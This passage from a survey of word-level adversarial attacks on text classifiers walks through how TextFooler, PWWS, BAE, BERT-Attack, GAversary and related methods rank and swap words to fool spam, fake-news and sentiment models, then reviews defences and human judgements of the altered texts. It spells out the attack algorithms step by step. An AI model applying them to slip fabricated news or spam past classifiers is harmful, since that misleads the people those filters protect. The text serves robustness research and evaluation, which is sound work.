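Lei and colleagues extend their proof to longer windows by treating each window as a unit. Diminishing returns can still fail for two words in the same window. Suppose someone reviews a yoga studio with "The opening lesson was slow and dull", and an attacker who may change two words wants the classifier to label it positive. The original has a confidence of 0.10 for that label. With invented scores, the greedy search goes like this:

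| Change | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| opening → first | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| lesson → class | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| slow → leisurely | 0.16 (best) | in place |
| dull → quiet | 0.14 | 0.21 (best) |

Greedy search ends with "The opening lesson was leisurely and quiet", which scores 0.21. The attacker could instead have written "The first class was slow and dull", which might score 0.62 if the classifier has learned that "first class" is praise. Both versions change two words, but the second flips the label and keeps all of the criticism. Greedy search never tries it because neither "first" nor "class" changes the score on its own, so it gets only 21% of the best possible gain.

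Functions that are nearly submodular have a weaker guarantee. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) gives it as 1 − e^(−γ), where γ measures how much of a joint gain the separate changes account for. The guarantee is the familiar 63% when γ is 1 and 39% when γ is 0.5. In the yoga example, γ is 0 because "first" and "class" gain nothing separately, so there is no guarantee.

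Real classifiers can break the rule too. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, measured one case on a BERT model trained on IMDB reviews. A substitution raised the model's confidence in the wrong label by 2.92 millionths on its own, and by 4.77 millionths after another word had been replaced with "cinema". These amounts are tiny, but the relative increase also grew, from 12% to 18%, so the softmax layer does not fully explain the effect.

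Liu and colleagues widened the search by letting the attacker restore an original word or exchange one replacement for another, and found that this consistently succeeded more often than greedy search. Their method still tests one change at a time, so it could miss "first class" too. Beam search, which Kuleshov and colleagues adopted in 2021, keeps several altered texts after each round, so it might keep a text with only "first" in place until the attacker tries "class". On Yelp reviews, beam search reduced an LSTM's accuracy to 5.9%, compared with 10.9% for a greedy search that ranked the words before replacing them.

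### Sentences first, then words

Lei and colleagues tested a two-stage attack in which the attacker moves to the second stage only if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label is still below 0.7.

1. **Sentences.** A paraphrasing model produces up to 15 versions of each sentence. The attacker discards any that are too far from the original in meaning, tests the rest one at a time, and keeps the best. This repeats until the confidence reaches 0.7 or the attacker has rewritten 20% of the sentences in a review or news article, or 60% in an email.
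2. **Words.** The attacker computes the gradient for each word in the rewritten text and picks the five words with the largest gradients. The attacker then tests combinations of replacements for these five words and keeps the best. This repeats until the confidence reaches 0.7 or 20% of the words have changed.

Lei and colleagues compare meanings using Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of one sentence must move in vector space to match those of another. Except in emails, word replacements must also satisfy a language-model rule like the one Kuleshov and colleagues used. A search over 15 paraphrases can prove that a classifier is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about any attack that works from a finite list.

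The first stage does not use gradients because a paraphrase often changes the number of words in a sentence, so the gradients no longer line up with the right positions. The second stage uses the gradient only to choose which positions to consider, and uses the classifier's output to choose which words to insert. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients more directly. Its attack represents each character as a vector with a 1 for that character and 0s elsewhere, and uses the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping one character for another. It can also swap words. Other researchers have since adapted HotFlip to attack search systems. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) explains that the attacker in these versions picks a random position and uses the gradient to shortlist replacements.

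Testing five words together could find pairs like "first class", but only if both words are among the five. A large gradient means the classifier is sensitive to a word, not that any of its synonyms would help. In a network that keeps only each filter's strongest response, a word that contributes to none of these responses has a gradient of zero. "Opening" and "lesson" could both have zero gradients, since the filter for "first class" has not yet responded to them.

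The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five words with 15 candidates each, plus the original word, allow 16^5 versions, or about a million. Searching a 200-word text one word at a time takes only 3,000 queries per round. Lei and colleagues' method was still faster than that search in their tests, which suggests that their rules on meaning and fluency left far fewer than 15 candidates for most words.

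### Results

Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional network and an LSTM on three tasks: separating real from fake news, filtering spam, and labelling Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They compared their attack with the published results of Kuleshov and colleagues, and also ran the older attack themselves with their own candidate words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

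| Task and classifier | No attack | Older attack, published | Older attack, rerun | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, convolutional | 93.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 35.4% |
| News, LSTM | 93.3% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| Spam, convolutional | 99.1% | 64.5% | 63.5% | 48.6% |
| Spam, LSTM | 99.7% | 39.8% | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Yelp, convolutional | 93.6% | 39.0% | 41.2% | 23.1% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 96.4% | 24.0% | 29.2% | 30.0% |

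The new attack did better in five of the six cases, but slightly worse against the LSTM on Yelp. Lei and colleagues nevertheless write that they flip more labels in both comparisons. For the LSTM on Yelp, Kuleshov and colleagues reported 24.0% in 2018 but 33.2% in 2021, and the new attack would beat the later figure.

Much of the improvement came from rewriting sentences. Lei and colleagues fooled the LSTM on about 5% of Yelp reviews when they changed only words, up to 10% of them, and on almost 60% of reviews when they first rewrote up to 60% of the sentences.

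They also compared the word stage alone with two other methods on the convolutional network. These are the attack success rates with limits of 5% and 20% of the words:

| Task | One word at a time | Gradient estimates only | Gradient-guided, five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 26.2%, 28.4% | 9.9%, 12.8% | 39.7%, 45.4% |
| Spam | 5.1%, 24.9% | 0.9%, 3.4% | 12.9%, 45.3% |
| Yelp | 12.7%, 45.0% | 4.2%, 9.1% | 20.7%, 55.9% |

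The gradient-guided method had the highest success rate in every comparison. With the 20% limit, it took about a quarter as long as changing one word at a time. Part of its advantage may come from the 5% dropout that Lei and colleagues left on during the attack, which made the classifier's output vary at random. They point out that this noise can hide the effect of a single changed word, while the effect of five is easier to detect. Switching dropout off would remove this noise from the comparison.

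Raising the limit from 5% to 20% made the one-word-at-a-time attack almost five times as successful on spam, but barely more successful on news. Something other than the limit therefore caused most of the failures on news.

Retraining on altered texts made the classifiers more robust. Lei and colleagues attacked 20% of the training texts, added the altered versions to the training set with the correct labels, and retrained the classifiers. The LSTM's accuracy under attack rose from 30.0% to 46.7% on Yelp and from 16.5% to 32.7% on news, though it still misclassified most of the altered news articles.

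### Did people still read the texts the same way?

Five people each read 60 texts, half of them altered. They labelled each text, and the majority decided. They also rated how likely it was that a human had written the text, on a scale from 1 to 5. The conference version, *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, gives the full results:

| Task | Correct labels, original | Correct labels, altered | Rating, original | Rating, altered |
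|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70% | 50% | 3.06 | 3.13 |
| Spam | 80% | 80% | 3.23 | 3.10 |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 1.93 | 2.10 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the altered texts are coherent and faithful to the originals. The Yelp and spam results are consistent with this, but the judges did no better than chance on altered news. If the 60 texts were divided evenly, each percentage is based on only ten texts, and the drop from 70% to 50% is a difference of two articles. The test is too small to show whether the attack misled readers. Similar ratings for human authorship also don't show that the meaning survived, since a fluent sentence can be false.

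Lei and colleagues also write that sentence-level changes almost perfectly preserve the meaning, but one of their own examples changes it. In an article about the 2016 Brussels bombings, the paraphrase turned five men who "played a part" in the attacks into five people who "took a shot" in them.

### Two limits and no rate of exchange

Lei and colleagues report that their attack needs fewer changed words than the older one, but their 20% word limit does not include words that change when the attacker rewrites a sentence. In one example, rewriting a single sentence turned an LSTM's label for a dog-grooming review from positive to negative, with 100% confidence both times. "Pricing" became "price", "also" disappeared, and "big name conglomerates out there" became "big names below". That is six word edits if each deletion counts as one, but the rewrite counts as one sentence toward the sentence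 limit and does not count toward the word limit. The Hamming distance can't measure the change because the two versions differ in length. A paraphrase that only added or removed a space would also count as one sentence.

The limits on rewritten sentences and replaced words do not combine into a single measure of effort. In a 200-word review with ten sentences, for example, they allow two rewritten sentences and 40 replaced words. Attack A rewrites two sentences and replaces five words, while attack B replaces 30 words and rewrites no sentences. If rewriting a sentence takes as much effort as replacing five words, A is equivalent to replacing 15 words and takes less effort than B. If it takes as much effort as replacing 15 words, A is equivalent to replacing 35 words and takes more effort than B. Both attacks are within the limits, but they cannot be ranked because Lei and colleagues do not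 say how many replaced words equal one rewritten sentence.

The 63% guarantee does not cover the combined attack either. It applies to one set of changes with one limit, whereas this attacker changes sentences up to one limit, then words up to another, without revisiting the sentences. Newer attacks also combine different kinds of change. *SentAttack* (2026), which targets search systems, first adds text to a document and then substitutes synonyms under a budget, such as a maximum number of edits. The budget covers only the substitutions, so a document with a long added passage and two substitutions would count as having two edits.

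## Synonym attacks that rank words first

Lei and colleagues limited how much of a text could change. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) instead limited how far each substitute could depart from the original word and sentence, and let the attacker change as many words as needed. Its attack, TextFooler, ranks the words once, like the Greedy Attack of Yang and colleagues, and replaces them in that order until the label flips. The researchers count the changed words afterwards.

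### How TextFooler ranks and filters

The attacker sees the classifier's confidence but not its internals. To rank the words, the attacker deletes each one in turn and records how much the confidence in the original label falls. If F_Y(X) is that confidence and X∖wᵢ is the text without its i-th word, the importance of the word is

Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)

If deleting a word flips the label, the attacker adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that word's score. With only two labels, this doubles the score, which moves the word up the list.

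The attacker then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list and works down the rest. For each word, the attacker does the following:

1. Take the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, and keep those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
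3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare the new text with the old one. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model, turns both into vectors, and the attacker discards the candidate if their similarity is below a threshold.
4. Query the classifier with the candidates that are left. If any of them flips the label, use the one that gives the most similar text, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most and move on to the next word.

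Step 3 of the published algorithm compares the new text with the text just before the latest substitution. Several substitutions can therefore each pass the filter but together move the text further from the original than the threshold would allow in a single step.

### Ranking by deletion and ranking by effect

A word can matter a great deal to the classifier and still have no useful synonym. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, address this with an attack called PWWS, which tests the synonyms before ranking the words. The score of the i-th word is

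Hᵢ = φ(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ

Here ΔPᵢ is the largest fall in confidence that any synonym of word i causes. S lists each word's saliency, which is the fall in confidence when the attacker replaces that word with "unknown". The softmax function φ converts the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, with φ(S)ᵢ proportional to e^(Sᵢ).

Suppose a classifier labels "A tedious plot, clumsy jokes and a hopeless ending" negative with a confidence of 0.94. Each of the six main words has four candidates, and "unknown" has the same effect as deletion. With invented figures, the two rankings look like this:

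| Word | Fall when deleted | Best candidate | Fall when substituted | PWWS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopeless | 0.24 | desperate | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| tedious | 0.14 | ponderous | 0.30 | 0.053 |
| clumsy | 0.08 | awkward | 0.18 | 0.030 |
| ending | 0.03 | finale | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| plot | 0.02 | storyline | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| jokes | 0.01 | gags | 0.02 | 0.003 |

TextFooler first replaces "hopeless", the word whose deletion lowers the confidence most, but the replacement lowers it only to 0.91. Replacing "tedious" then lowers it to 0.59, and replacing "clumsy" lowers it to 0.39, which flips the label after three changes. PWWS replaces "tedious" first, which lowers the confidence to 0.64, and then "clumsy", which lowers it to 0.44. This flips the label after two changes and leaves "hopeless" in the review.

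PWWS changes one fewer word than TextFooler but needs more queries. Both attacks query the original text once and then use one query to test each of its nine words. TextFooler next tests four candidates for each of three words, for a total of 22 queries. PWWS tests four candidates for each of six words before it changes anything, then queries the text with both changes, for a total of 35.

Saliency has little effect on the PWWS score, so in practice PWWS ranks words almost entirely by the effect of their best synonym. The ratio between two words' weights is e raised to the difference between their saliencies, which gives "hopeless" only 1.26 times the weight of "jokes". The effects of the best synonyms differ far more, by a factor of 15 between "tedious" and "jokes".

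Ren and colleagues compared three orders of replacement on IMDB film reviews, using the same rule for choosing synonyms. Replacing words from start to finish cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 10.0% and changed 15.1% of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone did little better, cutting accuracy to 9.6% and changing 14.4% of the words. The PWWS order cut accuracy to 5.5% and changed only 3.8% of the words. On an LSTM, the three orders differed much less, changing between 3.4% and 4.7% of the words.

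PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet. It can also replace a name, such as a place name, with another of the same type, choosing the one that occurs most often in texts with other labels. This replacement counts as one changed word, although it changes a fact.

### Substitutes from a language model

A synonym list offers the same substitutes for a word whatever sentence it appears in. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a list might offer "broke" for "poor". Their attack ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, but masks each word it replaces and has BERT fill the gap. BERT learned to predict missing words by training on a large collection of text, so its suggestions usually fit the grammar. They can still change the meaning, since "bad" fits the gap in "the food was ___" as well as "good" does. The attack therefore keeps only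 substitutes with the same part of speech, and requires the new sentence to have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible when BERT suggests replacements. If the attacker masked "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit the sentence as well as a word related to cats. Leaving the words in place also lets BERT suggest candidates for every position in one pass over the text. The attacker ranks words by masking each one and measuring the fall in the classifier's raw score for the correct label. For sentiment tasks, the attacker also removes antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms.

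BERT splits rare words into pieces, which makes them harder to replace. With 48 suggestions for each piece, a word in three pieces has 48³ = 110,592 possible replacements, which the attacker uses BERT to rank by how natural they are. This work requires no queries to the target classifier and doesn't add to the number of changed words. The TextAttack library now uses 8 suggestions per piece by default to keep the running time manageable, which reduces the possible replacements for such a word to 512.

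BAE can also insert words. On Yelp reviews, replacing words reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95% to 31%, and allowing both a replacement and an insertion at the same position reduced it to 12%. Garg and Ramakrishnan add replacements and insertions and divide by the length of the original text, so an insertion counts the same as a replacement even though it leaves every original word in place.

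### Results from 2019 and 2020

Li and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each data set. Each cell gives the accuracy under attack, the share of words changed and the average number of queries:

| Data set (average length) | Accuracy before | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news (885 words) | 97.8% | 19.3%, 11.7%, 4,403 | 15.5%, 1.1%, 1,558 |
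| IMDB reviews (215 words) | 90.9% | 13.6%, 6.1%, 1,134 | 11.4%, 4.4%, 454 |
| Yelp reviews (157 words) | 95.6% | 6.6%, 12.8%, 743 | 5.1%, 4.1%, 273 |
| AG's News (43 words) | 94.2% | 12.5%, 22.0%, 357 | 10.6%, 15.4%, 213 |

Which classifier looks harder to fool can depend on whether the changed words are measured as a percentage or a count. TextFooler changed 22.0% of the words in AG's News, or about 9 words, and 11.7% of the words in real and fake news, or about 104. The AG's News classifier therefore looks harder to fool by percentage but easier by count.

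The average for real and fake news also combines two very different results. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake one as real, which is what someone trying to get fabricated news past a filter needs to do.

Which words an attack replaces matters as well as how many. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy on AG's News was 80.8%, compared with 12.5% when they used the ranking. On short film-review excerpts, the accuracies were 68.3% and 11.5%.

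### What the attacks limit and what they only report

TextAttack divides every attack into four components. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, the transformation produces candidates, the constraints reject some of them, and the search method decides what to try next. The number of changed words limits an attack only if it is one of the constraints. This is how the four attacks compare:

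| Attack | What limits a substitute | Limit on changed words |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | none |
| PWWS | a WordNet synonym or a name of the same type | none |
| BAE | BERT's suggestions, part of speech, sentence similarity | none |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's suggestions, sentence similarity | 40% for most data sets |

TextAttack's list covers 16 attacks on classifiers and gives a limit on changed words for six of them. It gives none for the attack of Kuleshov and colleagues, who did set a limit of half the words, so the list may understate how many attacks have such a limit. Ten of the 16 constrain the similarity of words or sentences. Ren and colleagues include a maximum size of change in their definition of an adversarial example, but their algorithm never checks it and continues until the label flips or no words are left to replace.

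BERT-Attack's 40% limit on changed words is mainly a way of saving queries and has little to do with keeping the text similar. One of its creators told TextAttack's developers that most attacks need only a few changes, and that the limit is "only used to avoid too much queries on those very hard samples". According to the same correspondence, Li and colleagues applied the similarity filter after generating all the altered texts, with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 for data sets like IMDB. TextFooler filters each substitute during the search, so the two attacks in the results table worked under different restrictions.

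The filters in the software can also differ from the published description. TextAttack found that TextFooler's released code accepts word similarities as low as 0.5, not the 0.7 stated in the paper, which makes the word filter looser than described. The code also omits a division by π when it compares sentences, which makes the sentence filter much stricter than its nominal threshold suggests. At a threshold of 0.5, it rejects any substitute that turns the sentence's vector by more than about 29 degrees, whereas the correct formula would allow up to 90.

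Loosening a filter tends to lower the number of changed words. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT with and without the sentence filter:

| Data set | Filter | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review excerpts | on | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 | 0.65 |
| Film-review excerpts | off | 6.2% | 14.8% | 131 | 0.58 |
| IMDB reviews | on | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
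| IMDB reviews | off | 11.2% | 4.0% | 884 | 0.82 |

Without the filter, the altered texts are less similar to the originals, but the attack looks better on every other measure. It changes fewer words because each substitute can affect the classifier more. A low number of changed words can therefore result from a loose filter as well as from a fragile classifier. This comparison does not show whether the filters preserve meaning for human readers.

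Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, measured how much an attack's success depends on its candidate words and filters. They ranked words by the effect of deleting them and attacked the same BERT classifier on Yelp reviews with three sets of candidates, each with matching filters. The attack succeeded on 34% of reviews with close neighbours in word-vector space, 54% with WordNet synonyms and 92% with candidates from HowNet, a database of word meanings. When only the search method changed, the success rate with WordNet synonyms ranged from 54% to 75%. TextAttack advises against comparing published attacks directly because a higher success rate may come from looser constraints.

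A limit on changed words can still be informative when researchers vary it. Garg and Ramakrishnan did this on TREC, a collection of short questions. The classifiers were fairly robust when the attacker could change up to 20% of the words, and raising the limit beyond 40–50% made little further difference. A 50% limit allows only three or four changes in a TREC question but more than a hundred in an IMDB review.

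### GAversary and the results of 2026

GAversary, the attack that Singh and colleagues published in June 2026, does not rank words at all. It starts with a population of altered texts, combines pairs of them, and adds further substitutions at random positions. Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE and with A2T, an attack from 2021 that ranks words by gradient and was designed to be fast enough for training. These are the results on AG's News:

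| Attack | Word-based convolutional network: accuracy, words changed, queries | BERT: accuracy, words changed, queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 95.1% |
| A2T | 82.2%, 8.5%, 27 | 82.9%, 7.7%, 27 |
| BAE | 73.9%, 6.7%, 114 | 81.6%, 7.3%, 123 |
| GAversary | 56.9%, 13.1%, 204 | 73.2%, 12.3%, 218 |

GAversary was the strongest attack on the convolutional network and changed the most words, but A2T changed more words than BAE and did less damage. Ordering the three attacks by words changed therefore does not order them by strength. In this table, the attacks that made more queries did more damage, and GAversary made nearly twice as many queries as BAE.

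Part of GAversary's high count probably comes from its design. Every text in the starting population has up to five replaced words, and the attack stops as soon as one text fools the classifier. On AG's News, its count is 13.1% of 43 words, which is between five and six words. The attack does not test whether one or two changes would be enough, so its count is weak evidence of how many changes the classifier can withstand.

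GAversary also has no limits on part of speech or sentence similarity, while BAE does. TextAttack warns about this kind of comparison because the looser constraints may account for some of the difference. Results from different years are even harder to compare. In 2019, Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 12.5%, compared with 73.2% for GAversary in 2026. The newer study did not include TextFooler, and the two studies used different candidates and search settings.

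The classifiers in that study are small by current standards. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) cites recent evidence that large language models used as classifiers are also vulnerable to altered texts. One example is the Charmer attack on a Llama 2 classifier, though Charmer edits characters instead of replacing words.

### Queries as a second cost

The number of changed words doesn't reflect how many queries the attacker needed to find them. A service may charge for each query, limit how many a user can send, or block an account that sends hundreds of nearly identical texts. An attacker may therefore choose to change an extra word rather than send another thousand queries.

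Yoo and colleagues gave every search method the same candidate words and filters, so differences in the results come from the search. The table shows their results for attacks on BERT that replace words in Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms. They averaged the number of queries over successful attacks and measured the share of changed words on the reviews that every method attacked successfully.

| Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
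|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 11.2% | 118 |
| Ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% | 9.4% | 238 |
| Ranked by PWWS | 58.2% | 6.1% | 395 |
| Greedy, testing every word again each round | 63.2% | 4.8% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 67.3% | 4.5% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 9.7% | 28,971 |

Each method from random order to beam search changed fewer words and used more queries than the one above it. Particle swarm optimisation, which evolves a population of 60 texts, used the most queries and succeeded most often, but changed about as many words as ranking by deletion.

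The table shows roughly how many extra queries it takes to leave one more word unchanged. In a 150-word review, full greedy search changes about seven fewer words than ranking by deletion and uses 1,242 more queries, or about 180 per word. Beam search reduces the changes by less than half a word more and uses another 8,194 queries, or about 18,000 per word. An attacker willing to use 1,000 queries to keep one more word unchanged would choose greedy search over both other methods.

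Random order succeeded almost as often as ranking by deletion here. Jin and colleagues found a large difference, but they held the share of changed words fixed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the attacker continue through the whole text. Random order often succeeds too when the attacker can change enough words, so ranking mainly reduced the number of changes. With HowNet candidates, however, ranking by deletion succeeded on 92% of Yelp reviews and random order on only 72%.

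The length of the text affects which method needs the fewest queries. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length when the attacker ranks the words once, but with the square of the length in full greedy search. The difference almost disappears on short film-review excerpts, where PWWS used 71 queries against greedy search's 69 and succeeded slightly less often. When Yoo and colleagues allowed only a few queries per text, changing words in random order did better at first than ranking them by deletion, because the ranking uses one query for every word before the attacker changes anything.

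An attacker can avoid querying the target by attacking a different classifier and reusing the altered texts, but this often fails. Jin and colleagues tried it with altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one of three classifiers. The other two still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly.

Counting queries also misses part of the attacker's effort. On film-review excerpts, GAversary made more queries than BAE against the convolutional network but took 66 seconds, compared with 666 for BAE. BAE has to run BERT to find substitutes for each word, which takes time without adding queries. When the target was a BERT classifier, each query took longer, and GAversary took 1,547 seconds, compared with 1,484 for BAE.

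### When the classifier returns only a label

The ranking methods stop working if the classifier returns only a label, as the spam filter did for Lowd and Meek's spammer. Deleting any one word from the "tedious plot" review leaves the label negative, so every word gets the same importance score.

Label-only attacks avoid this problem by replacing many words with synonyms until the label flips, then looking for a version that is closer to the original and still has the wrong label. TextHacker (2022) uses the results of earlier queries to estimate which words matter. TextHoaxer (2022) is designed for a limited number of queries and improves a single altered text instead of a population of them.

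In these attacks, the number of changed words depends on how long the attacker keeps trying to restore original words after the label flips. Suppose the label of a 60-word review flips after 25 replacements. Trying to restore each original word once takes 25 queries and might leave ten replacements. An attacker with only ten queries left could restore at most ten words, leaving at least 15 replacements. An attacker who cares only about the label could stop at the first success and leave all 25. The classifier is equally vulnerable in all three cases.

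### Defences against word substitution

Defenders have used both the number of changed words and the similarity limits as measures of robustness. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on altered film reviews, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% and the share of changed words from 16.7% to 21.0%, and they took both as signs that the attack had become harder. Certified defences guarantee that no permitted substitution changes the label. SAFER (2020) derives such a guarantee by classifying many copies of a text with randomly chosen synonyms. According to Bouri and colleagues, another method, ARC, becomes less effective as the number of permitted substitutions grows. Their own defence, S-GBT, allows the attacker to replace every word with any of its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in vector space. Training then limits how strongly the classifier's output responds to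 changes in the word vectors, and how quickly that response can change. On the Yahoo data set, they certified 90.7% accuracy, about 23.4% better than an earlier method that limited only the strength of the response. The guarantee depends on how far each word moves, so a single distant substitute can break it even if dozens of close ones cannot. It also applies only to the chosen neighbours, which may not include BERT-Attack's suggestions.

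## Human tests of lightly changed texts

Researchers often take a low modification count as a sign that an altered text still means the same thing and looks natural. Two invented reviews show how this can go wrong:

| Original | Altered | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| I would never stay at this hotel again | I would gladly stay at this hotel again | 1 of 8 |
| The big sofa arrived quickly and looks great in our little lounge | The large couch came fast and looks great in our small lounge | 5 of 12 |

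The single change reverses the first reviewer's verdict, while the five changes leave the second review's meaning intact. Yet only the first edited review would fall within BERT-Attack's limit of 40%.

Real attacks produce similar reversals. When TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a short film review, the classifier switched its label from negative to positive, and a human reader might well have switched too.

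### Ten judges per text

The "memorable" example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020). The paper distinguishes four things an attacker may need to preserve: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and an unsuspicious appearance. A modification count measures only overlap. Morris, Lifland and colleagues tested whether TextFooler and GeneticAttack preserve the other three. GeneticAttack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), evolves a population of altered texts.

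To test meaning, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and data set, and collected ten answers per example from workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers saw both versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for success. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

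GeneticAttack's creators had reported that people labelled its texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Part of the difference may come from the question people were asked. According to Morris and colleagues, people tend to call two sentences similar when they share many words, even if the meanings differ. Changing few words can therefore raise a text's similarity rating even when its meaning changes. Yang and colleagues, and Lei and colleagues, had instead relied mainly on whether people still gave the altered text the right label.

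In the test of suspicion, the workers saw a mix of original film-review excerpts and versions altered by TextFooler, and judged which were "computer-altered". They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered texts and 19% of the originals.

LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. One of TextFooler's altered texts began "A grates, lanky flick".

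### Matching the filters to the judges

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and changed its filters:

1. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between the two words from 0.5 to 0.9.
2. They generated altered texts at five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. They chose 0.98, where the workers on average agreed that the meaning survived.
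3. They rejected any substitution that introduced an error LanguageTool could detect.

The table shows the results before and after these changes. In the last two data sets, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Data set | Meaning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film-review excerpts | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
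| SNLI sentence pairs | not tested | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not tested | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Workers also found the new texts harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time instead of 69.2%. Removing the word filter made the most difference, raising the attack's success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing only the sentence filter raised it to 22.9%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 5.8%.

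Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This holds for the attacks they tested, but a similarity threshold of 0.9 probably also excludes many good synonyms. An attacker who could recognise those synonyms would succeed more often.

### Are the substitutes synonyms?

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the substitutes in 4,140 AG's News texts altered by PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet. Only about 20% of the 26,600 replaced words received a synonym that matched the sense of the original word. Another 75% received a synonym for a different sense, and about 4% received a different form of the same word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits the sense of "recommend" but "urge" does not. The average text had more than six replacements,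 of which only one or two were synonyms in the right sense.

Candidate sets from other sources contained even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News. When the candidates came from the word vectors that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. When they came from BERT filling in a masked word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36.

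These figures probably understate the number of usable substitutes. Software determined the sense of each word, and WordNet separates senses that a reader might treat as the same. Some candidates that WordNet does not list as synonyms might also fit the sentence, but Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge them.

They then tested whether the usual filters could remove the bad candidates. Word vectors separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.63 for separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. It was 0.43 for separating them from other forms of the same word, because "recommends" is typically closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours changes of word form.

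LanguageTool, a grammar checker, misses many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which it found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. The tightened version of TextFooler introduced no errors that LanguageTool could detect, but its texts may still contain wrong verb forms.

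A more basic weakness of the sentence filter is that its similarity score depends mostly on how many words have changed, so it partly repeats the modification count instead of checking the meaning independently. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per text and measured similarity with TextFooler's sentence encoder. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words generally left it above 0.80, and many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower.

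### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Of these surveys, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) had the most participants. The researchers recruited 378 adults, 200 through the paid survey site Prolific and the rest through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. Each person saw nine altered reviews, one from each of nine word-level attacks. The reviews came from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes and were at most 50 words long.

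The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Participants read five altered and five original reviews, one at a time. They labelled each as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought had changed.
2. They read four more altered reviews, learned how many words had changed in each, and tried to pick them out.
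3. They compared these four reviews with the originals and rated how well the meaning survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

The table gives the results for six of the attacks. FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack.

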